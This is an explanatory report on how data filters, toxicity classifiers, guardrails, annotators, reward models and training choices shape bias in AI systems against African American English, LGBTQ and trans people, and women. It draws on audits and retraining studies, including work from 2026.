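Dodge and colleagues measured how strongly 22 kinds of identity term were associated with deletion and found the strongest link for sexual-orientation terms, including "heterosexual". They didn't publish a removal rate for pages that mention gay people, but they did read a small sample of the deleted pages. In that sample, 22% of the pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless. Some discussed same-sex marriage. The list therefore made many mistakes, much as YouTube's Restricted Mode did with LGBTQ videos, but most of the deleted pages in the sample were sexual or offensive.

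#### Text in African American English

Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate each page's dialect from its words. The list deleted 42% of the pages that the program assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English.

The 42% figure is uncertain because the program often misjudged the dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to read C4 pages that the same program had labeled African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages labeled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those labeled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate therefore covers both pages that use the dialect and pages that only share some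 of its vocabulary.

Still, Deas and colleagues found that the list reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of African American English they checked. Sentences without "is", such as "he running", became much rarer. The team also tested 16 automated filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

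The dialect was already rare before the list was applied. By Deas and colleagues' count, the program assigned 0.11% of C4's pages to it before that step and about 0.08% afterwards. Dropping the list would restore many pages, but the dialect would still be very rare. Most of the shortage comes from what people publish on web pages, what Common Crawl copies, or C4's other rules, such as deleting any page that a language detector is less than 99% sure is English.

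### Dialect and toxicity labels

Many newer filters are classifiers, which learn from annotators' labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets and found that annotators had labelled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. The correlations between dialect and label were 0.42 and 0.35. These figures don't prove that the annotators were biased, because the researchers who collected one set had searched for terms from a hate speech database, which may have brought in unusually offensive tweets in the dialect.

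Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets the annotators hadn't objected to, one classifier wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier had therefore made the difference between the dialects larger than it was in the labels. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, the same classifier flagged 20% of Black users' tweets as offensive and 13.5% of white users'.

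*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets were more likely to label tweets in African American English as abusive. Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%.

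#### What annotators know about the writer

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators judge the dialect differently when they know what it is. They had people rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. One group received no information about dialect, another saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third had to consider the writer's likely race.

| Instructions | Share of ratings that said a tweet in African American English could offend someone |
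|---|---|
| No information | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% |
| Writer's likely race | 30.1% |

The tweets were the same, so the instructions caused the difference. Some annotators may have given lower ratings only because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. But if the lower ratings are more accurate, developers can correct part of this bias by changing the instructions, without collecting more text.

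About 75% of these annotators were white, but hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to fix the problem. In a later paper, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they rated posts in African American English. Only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. In the paper's second study, with 571 posts and 173 people, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive than liberal annotators did.

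Annotators' beliefs affected their ratings of racist posts much more. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found such posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. So a company that recruits a racially balanced group of annotators without considering their attitudes could still get labels that are too strict on the dialect and too lenient on racism.

### Quality filters and wealthier places

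Developers also remove text they consider badly written or useless. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell random web pages apart from text in preferred sources, such as Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. OpenAI then favoured web pages that resembled the preferred sources.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a copy of this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because researchers can learn a good deal about the writers' community from a school's address. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban or better-educated areas.

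Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. But the advantages often occur together. By the study's estimates, a paper from a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one from a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Together, the measured characteristics of schools and places explained only 14% of the variation between papers.

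An article's subject often mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower than similar ones that didn't, which disadvantages people who write about their own lives. The filter didn't give reliable news sites higher scores than unreliable ones, so "quality" here meant resemblance to certain kinds of writing.

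These filters don't always disadvantage the groups in this report. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people in samples of web text before and after filtering. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But a quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men.

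By their figures, women from all regions made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The word list would reduce that to 21.2%, while the quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. The word list removes mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, but it changes women's overall share very little. Some of the loss is intended, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed.

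### The June 2026 audit

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to trans people and to guardrails. They took 102,727 English documents from an August 2024 copy of Common Crawl and looked for sentences that mentioned a person's gender or region of origin. They tested four filters:

- Hatebase, a list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs
- Shutterstock, the list of mostly sexual words used for C4
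- Dolma, a toxicity classifier
- HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse

They also tested three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge. The table compares mentions of transgender and cisgender (non-transgender) people.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
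| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The sexual-word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often. The slur list flagged them less often, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of words about trans people. The two classifiers showed little difference. The pattern was similar for gender, with Llama Guard flagging 30.1% of mentions of women and 19.4% of mentions of men.

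#### What the flag rates measure

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the sexual-word list doesn't necessarily remove 77% of all sentences about trans people. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention trans people and 1,000 mention cisgender people, and the filters together flag 100 of the first group and 200 of the second. The sexual-word list would then have flagged about 77 sentences about trans people and 97 about cisgender people. It would remove fewer sentences about trans people than about cisgender people, even though the table shows a higher rate for trans people.

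If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, as the paper describes, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so the selection or the thresholds must have differed from the published description.

Pornography may account for part of the gap, because pornographic sites often use words for trans people as labels. The results for Central Americans suggest a similar problem. The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of those mentions, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates this high would be surprising for ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama, and many of the sentences may have come from near-identical sexual advertisements. Researchers could test this by removing duplicates and pornographic pages and recalculating the rates.

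The guardrail results need extra caution because the audit presented isolated web sentences as if a user had typed them. A guardrail might treat the same words differently in a real conversation.

#### What the annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged.

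The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, which sounds high, but they would have agreed often by chance because they kept most sentences. Two people who each kept five sentences in six at random would agree about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.46 is moderate. Stranisci and colleagues also deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Automated systems probably make more mistakes on such sentences, so the students might have kept a smaller share of a random sample of flagged text.

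The students' reasons show that some choices were difficult. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", because removing them would make sex workers less visible. They also wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information. One of these, which Dolma had flagged, was about examining warts. A larger group of annotators, including trans people and sex workers, might have chosen differently.

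### Raters in post-training

Annotators also influence a chatbot after pretraining. In one common method, they read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Through this process, a preference shared by a small group of annotators can affect every answer the chatbot gives.

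Outsiders know little about who these raters are. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the datasets behind reward models include little information about the people who made the choices. Raters' race or attitudes could therefore plausibly explain a particular chatbot's bias, but this has not been proven.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on questions and answers in mainstream English and on versions a program had converted into African American English. All 17 predicted the preferred answer less accurately in the dialect, by four percentage points on average, and for 12 the drop was statistically significant. In one case, a reward model gave a higher score to refusing a request for a partner's iPhone PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but to giving away the PIN when the request was in the dialect.

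All 17 reward models also scored mainstream English higher than text converted into African American English, but the conversions could sound unnatural. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English, nine to African American English, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited, because the human-written texts weren't answers to questions, which are what reward models normally score. Together, the results are good evidence that reward models are less reliable on converted dialect text, but only weak evidence that they score the dialect itself lower.

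There is less evidence on trans people. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anaelia Ovalle and others on how harms to people outside traditional gender categories, such as language that doesn't respect a person's gender, persist in aligned models, which are trained to follow human preferences. If a harm was present before post-training and remains afterwards, raters failed to correct it but didn't necessarily cause it. The hidden associations that Hofmann and colleagues found with African American English also persisted through post-training.

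### The case for filtering

Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text. Removing the word list from C4's filtering would restore about 30 million pages. If their sample is representative, roughly 9 million of those would be largely sexual, and others would be hateful. The groups that lose ordinary text to filters are also frequent targets of sexual and hateful text. Web captions already sexualise Latinas and Black women, and a model trained on unfiltered pages would learn from more such text.

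Restoring text in African American English could also bring back caricatures of it. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the C4 texts in the dialect may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. Some of the texts came from companies' social media accounts. The annotators were all native speakers but agreed only slightly on which texts were suitable, and no more than expected by chance on which were stereotypical, so the figure is uncertain.

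Filtering can also make a model safer. Stranisci and colleagues cite research by Shayne Longpre and others, who found that removing toxic text reduced unsafe output but somewhat lowered performance on other tests. But a model trained on few examples of abuse may also be worse at recognising it, as Longpre and others found for toxicity, which would disadvantage the same groups.

Developers have options besides a crude word list and no filter at all. They could delete a single sentence instead of the whole page, or have people check pages that contain reclaimed slurs. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team labelled toxic text without removing it and used the labels later in training. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects before relying on it.

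Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often each filter flags text about different groups. These figures would be most useful if they covered all the text, not only sentences a filter had already flagged, and if they separated abuse and pornography from ordinary writing. Outsiders can rarely calculate them for current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that most developers don't release the programs they used to filter their data, and recent reports tend to describe the filters only in general terms.

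## Experiments that change the training data

Retraining a model on altered data can show that the original data caused its bias, which an audit of the dataset can't do. A public argument in June 2020 raised the question of how much of the problem such experiments can explain.

### The dispute between Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru

Researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph into a sharp face. On June 20, someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist at the time, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE depended on a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

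Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was "sick of this framing" (Synced, 2020). She objected to blaming AI's harms on dataset bias alone. She had earlier said that fairness is "about society as well", in a talk quoted by Last Week in AI. In a report copied by the AI Incident Database, Raji, who had re-audited face-analysis software, called it negligent not to have tested PULSE on people of colour and thought this reflected who gets to build such systems.

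LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he listed five causes: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. But he held that data is the main cause in modern systems, because they learn their own features from raw pictures instead of using features that engineers design.

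Other researchers thought this understated the role of design. One of them, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed out that the choice of error measure can change how people look even when the data stays the same. Suppose a blurred patch of skin comes from a light face (brightness 0.8) in 75% of the training examples and from a dark face (0.4) in the other 25%. A program that minimises the average squared error will choose the mean:

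0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7

A program that minimises the average absolute error will choose the median, 0.8. El Mhamdi expected this second measure to produce more Black faces, but in this example it makes the skin lighter. His main point was that the same examples can lead to different results, and they do here. Objectives also matter outside image processing. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* argues that a lending program could do harm even with unbiased data, and the health-care algorithm selected many more Black patients when researchers changed only what it predicted.

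PULSE's creators blamed their training data and retrained the system on a more diverse set of faces. Its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. This suggests more varied data can't correct every error.

Retraining can test LeCun's explanation of the Obama picture, but not Raji's complaint. Testing PULSE on a few dozen Black faces before its release would have revealed the fault, whatever its technical cause.

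### Swapping pronouns

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 language models built for this kind of experiment. The team trained all the models on public text in a known order and saved 154 copies of each during training. Researchers can therefore start from a saved copy, change the text that comes after it and rerun the rest of the training.

Biderman and colleagues changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% of the training text, and in another version in the last 21%. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the test the researchers had chosen. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, this is good evidence that the pronouns affected the bias. Swapping pronouns everywhere would be impractical as a remedy because it would introduce factual errors, such as calling Abraham Lincoln "she".

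Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made narrower changes in *Rewriting History*. They tested whether a model could work out whom a pronoun refers to, which models do better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of a profession, such as "she" for a nurse. They found the training documents that mentioned the professions, swapped the gender of the pronouns and retrained the model on that stretch of text. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. They point out that the pronouns could be a cause of the bias without being the only one. The remaining bias could come from documents their search missed or from text the model was trained on earlier.

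*Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023) reports that a small amount of further training can also reduce gender bias. The researchers replaced gendered words in a few carefully chosen examples with phrases that treat the sexes equally, then further trained existing models on them. Some examples came from StereoSet, a bias test, so the improvement may partly reflect training on test material.

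Similar experiments on race or dialect would be harder. Replacing "he" with "she" changes one word, but to test where the prejudice against African American English comes from, researchers would have to rewrite whole sentences or remove the parodies of Black speech that Hofmann and colleagues suspect contribute to it.

### The November 2026 study of training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed bias through every stage of training by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Some came from ten models trained on the same text with different random seeds, which set a model's starting state and the order of its text. Others came from 25 models trained on different mixtures of text.

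#### What the score means

The study used two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which pair a stereotyped sentence with a similar one that contradicts the stereotype. One pair in CrowS-Pairs is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". For each sentence, the researchers took the logarithm of the probability the model gave it and divided by the sentence's length in bytes, roughly its number of characters. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence came out higher. One model, OLMo 2 1B, preferred the stereotype in 1,001 of 1,677 pairs at the end of pretraining:

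1,001 / 1,677 ≈ 59.7%

In principle, a score of 50% is neutral. The score measures how often a model prefers stereotypes, regardless of how strong each preference is.

Training moved both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B towards the stereotypes on the pairs about sexual orientation. Before training, when the models couldn't have learned anything about gay people, OLMo 2 1B scored about 27% and Pythia 1B scored 22%. After training, they scored 44% and 46%. The 25 recipe models' low average of 43.1% on these pairs therefore doesn't necessarily show that they favoured gay people.

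Yahia and colleagues don't explain the low starting point, but the division by length probably contributes to it. An untrained model treats all word pieces as about equally likely. Suppose a sentence about gay people and its counterpart about heterosexual people each have eight pieces, and each piece has a log-probability of −10.8. Both sentences total −86.4. If the first has 40 bytes and the second, with its longer word, has 49, the scores are:

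−86.4 / 40 = −2.16 and −86.4 / 49 ≈ −1.76

The second number is higher, so the untrained model's result counts as a preference for the sentence about heterosexual people. WinoQueer, the test built from a community survey, avoids much of this problem by leaving the identity words out of the comparison.

There are also only 93 pairs about sexual orientation, so a single model's score of 43% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Averaging 25 models doesn't solve this, because they were all tested on the same pairs.

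#### An early rise

OLMo 2 1B scored 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs before training and 58.1% after 130,000 steps, which is 6.8% of its pretraining. Its score rose by less than two points over the remaining 93%. The model's general ability to predict text also improved fastest during those first 130,000 steps.

Yahia and colleagues suspect that models learn stereotypes the way they learn grammar and facts, by picking up which words go together. For the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", they used pointwise mutual information to compare how strongly "Italy" is associated with "lazy" and with "diligent" in a sample of the training text. They then tested whether models leaned more towards a stereotype when the text favoured it more, after adjusting for sentence length and how common the words were. The models showed no such relationship before training. By step 2,000 it was statistically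 significant on both tests, and in OLMo 2 1B it lasted through post-training.

This result fits the association explanation well, but it is a correlation, because the researchers didn't remove the word pairings and retrain the models. The pronoun experiments are stronger evidence of cause. They also show that bias learned early isn't fixed, since altering only the last 7% of Pythia's training text reduced it. A model's score may stay level for most of training because the same associations keep recurring in the text.

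#### Changing the recipe

The 25 recipe models provide experimental evidence because they had the same design and amount of training but different text. The ten models trained on the same collection with different seeds show how much scores vary by chance. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On the 72 pairs about physical appearance, their scores differed by as much as 19 points.

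The table shows how the overall scores changed with the recipe. Dolma, Falcon+CC and DCLM are large public collections made mostly from web text, and FLAN is a set of example tasks with answers.

| Change to the training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Dolma without FLAN | 56.2% → 55.3% | 61.0% → 61.4% |
| Only the top 10% of Falcon+CC by a quality filter | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
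| Only the top 10% of DCLM by the same filter | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Only the top 3% of DCLM by educational value | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

Removing Reddit, a source that Bender, Gebru and colleagues had criticised, moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A developer who used only one test could therefore conclude that removing Reddit had reduced racial bias or increased it, depending on the test. The overall changes were so small that a different random seed could have produced them.

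Mixing collections also had no consistent effect. A model trained on 75% DCLM and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either collection alone.

Keeping only the most educational pages produced the largest change in the table. The CrowS-Pairs score fell by seven points, more than changing the random seed typically causes, although the StereoSet score fell by only two. Educational pages may contain fewer stereotypes, but the model may also have learned less about everyday language, which would leave its score closer to the untrained level. Comparing the models' general language ability would help distinguish these explanations.

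These results show that the choice of text can change bias scores, but they don't support a simple rule about which sources to remove.

#### Little change in post-training

OLMo 2 1B still scored 59.7% on CrowS-Pairs after post-training. To see whether post-training had changed anything inside the models, Yahia and colleagues scrambled a model's internal representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original signals one place at a time to find which ones brought the preference back. In three model families, these were in the same places before and after post-training, and signals copied from either version also restored the preference in the other.

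This intervention changes the model rather than its data, so it shows where the model handles a stereotype but not which text it learned the stereotype from. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address bias during pretraining and can't rely on post-training alone. Their tests support this for the probabilities a model gives to sentences, but provide less evidence about how a chatbot answers a user, which post-training mainly aims to change.

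### The October 2026 study of occupations

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a large change in models' writing during post-training. Four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't give the person's gender, the model had to choose one. Another program then classified each story's subject as a man or a woman.

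Compared with the version before post-training, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, training on example answers. They were 2.77 times as high after the second stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times as high after the third, training on tasks that a program can check. If half of the people in the original stories had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would make that 76%:

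3.14 / (3.14 + 1) ≈ 0.76

The final model chose women at rates above their share of the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. It still rarely made a carpenter or mechanic a woman. Post-training therefore increased how often the model chose women but did not remove the stereotypes about which jobs they do.

#### The missing cause in the data

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2.1 million examples used in the first stage. Feminine words such as "she" and "mother" appeared 2,412,130 times and masculine ones 2,239,724 times. This 7.7% surplus is far too small to explain odds more than twice as high. Examples that mentioned an occupation associated it with men more often than with women.

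This counts against the idea that the model simply copied the balance of men and women in its examples. But it doesn't rule out the data as the cause, because a few thousand stories with mostly female characters might not show up in a total count. Removing those stories and repeating the first stage would test this, but Gadhia and colleagues only compared existing versions of the model.

Different prompts may also explain part of the first increase. The original model had to continue a text that began in the first person, while the later versions were given an instruction. The later versions were all given the same prompts, and the differences between them were small enough to be uncertain.

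When the prompt gave a gender, stories about men became more varied in content after every stage of post-training. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage, and by the end they were no more varied than before post-training.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can keep the same preferences between sentences and still learn to write about more women. The dialect experiment found a similar split between open and hidden associations.

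### From small open models to leading systems

The largest model in Yahia and colleagues' study had 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each of the 25 recipe models had about one billion and was trained on only 100 billion word pieces, compared with four trillion for OLMo 2 1B. Researchers use such models because small models are affordable to retrain and because their developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Companies publish neither for their leading systems, so applying these results to those systems is an inference.

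The inference is strongest for pretraining, because large and small models learn in the same basic way, and several studies have found stronger hidden associations in larger ones. The inference is weaker for post-training, because leading companies use their own examples and ratings, and some models learn to reason before they answer. The extra women in OLMo 3's stories may reflect choices that other developers didn't make.

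A company could test its own models without retraining them from scratch. The shorter pronoun experiment changed only 7% of Pythia's training, about 21 billion of 300 billion tokens.

### Retraining on balanced faces

*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) comes close to testing LeCun's prediction about Senegal. The researchers trained the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA separately on three sets of pictures, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the faces were Black and the rest were white. People judged the race of the generated faces. The racial mix of each generator's output roughly matched its training set, so changing the data changed the result, as LeCun had predicted.

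The same study also supports his critics. Many developers use a setting called truncation, which makes a generator's pictures look better by keeping them closer to the average face. In a generator trained on the mostly white collection behind PULSE, stronger truncation increased the proportion of white faces even though the training data stayed the same.

These results are about which faces a generator produces. They don't show that balanced data would make face recognition equally accurate for everyone.

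### Whether image generators amplify their data

A generator that merely copies its data would be easier to correct than one that exaggerates it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion with its training pictures for 62 occupations. They measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split:

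amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

In one example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the generated pictures, so the amplification is 15 percentage points. The average across occupations was 12.6 points.

Much of this came from an unfair comparison. The researchers asked for "a photo of the face of an engineer", without mentioning gender, but many training captions do, especially when the person departs from the stereotype. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures of mechanics show women. The captions would leave out gender for 64 of the women and 560 of the men, so women would appear in only about 10% of the pictures whose captions don't mention gender. A generator that matched those pictures would seem to have halved the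 proportion of women.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.7 |
| Only captions without gender that also resemble the request | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the requests | 0.7 |

The last comparison is the fairest test of copying, but it makes the task easy because many of the captions specify the gender to draw. For the captions that didn't mention gender, the figure was 2.1 points. Stable Diffusion therefore seems to have amplified the gender skew in its data a little, but much less than the simple comparison suggests. Seshadri and colleagues didn't retrain the program, so their study can't show that the captions caused the remaining skew.

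Gadhia and colleagues cite a study by Marion Thaler and others that found that an earlier OLMo language model amplified the links between gender and occupation in its training text. The same caution applies here, because a short test prompt may differ from ordinary web text just as a short request differs from a caption.

Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten, whether or not the image generator has amplified the bias in its training data. If captions tend to mention gender when the engineer is a woman, adding more pictures with captions like "female engineer" may do little for requests for just an "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest instead rewriting the captions to resemble the way people ask for pictures. Retraining the generator on the same pictures with new captions would show how much this helps.
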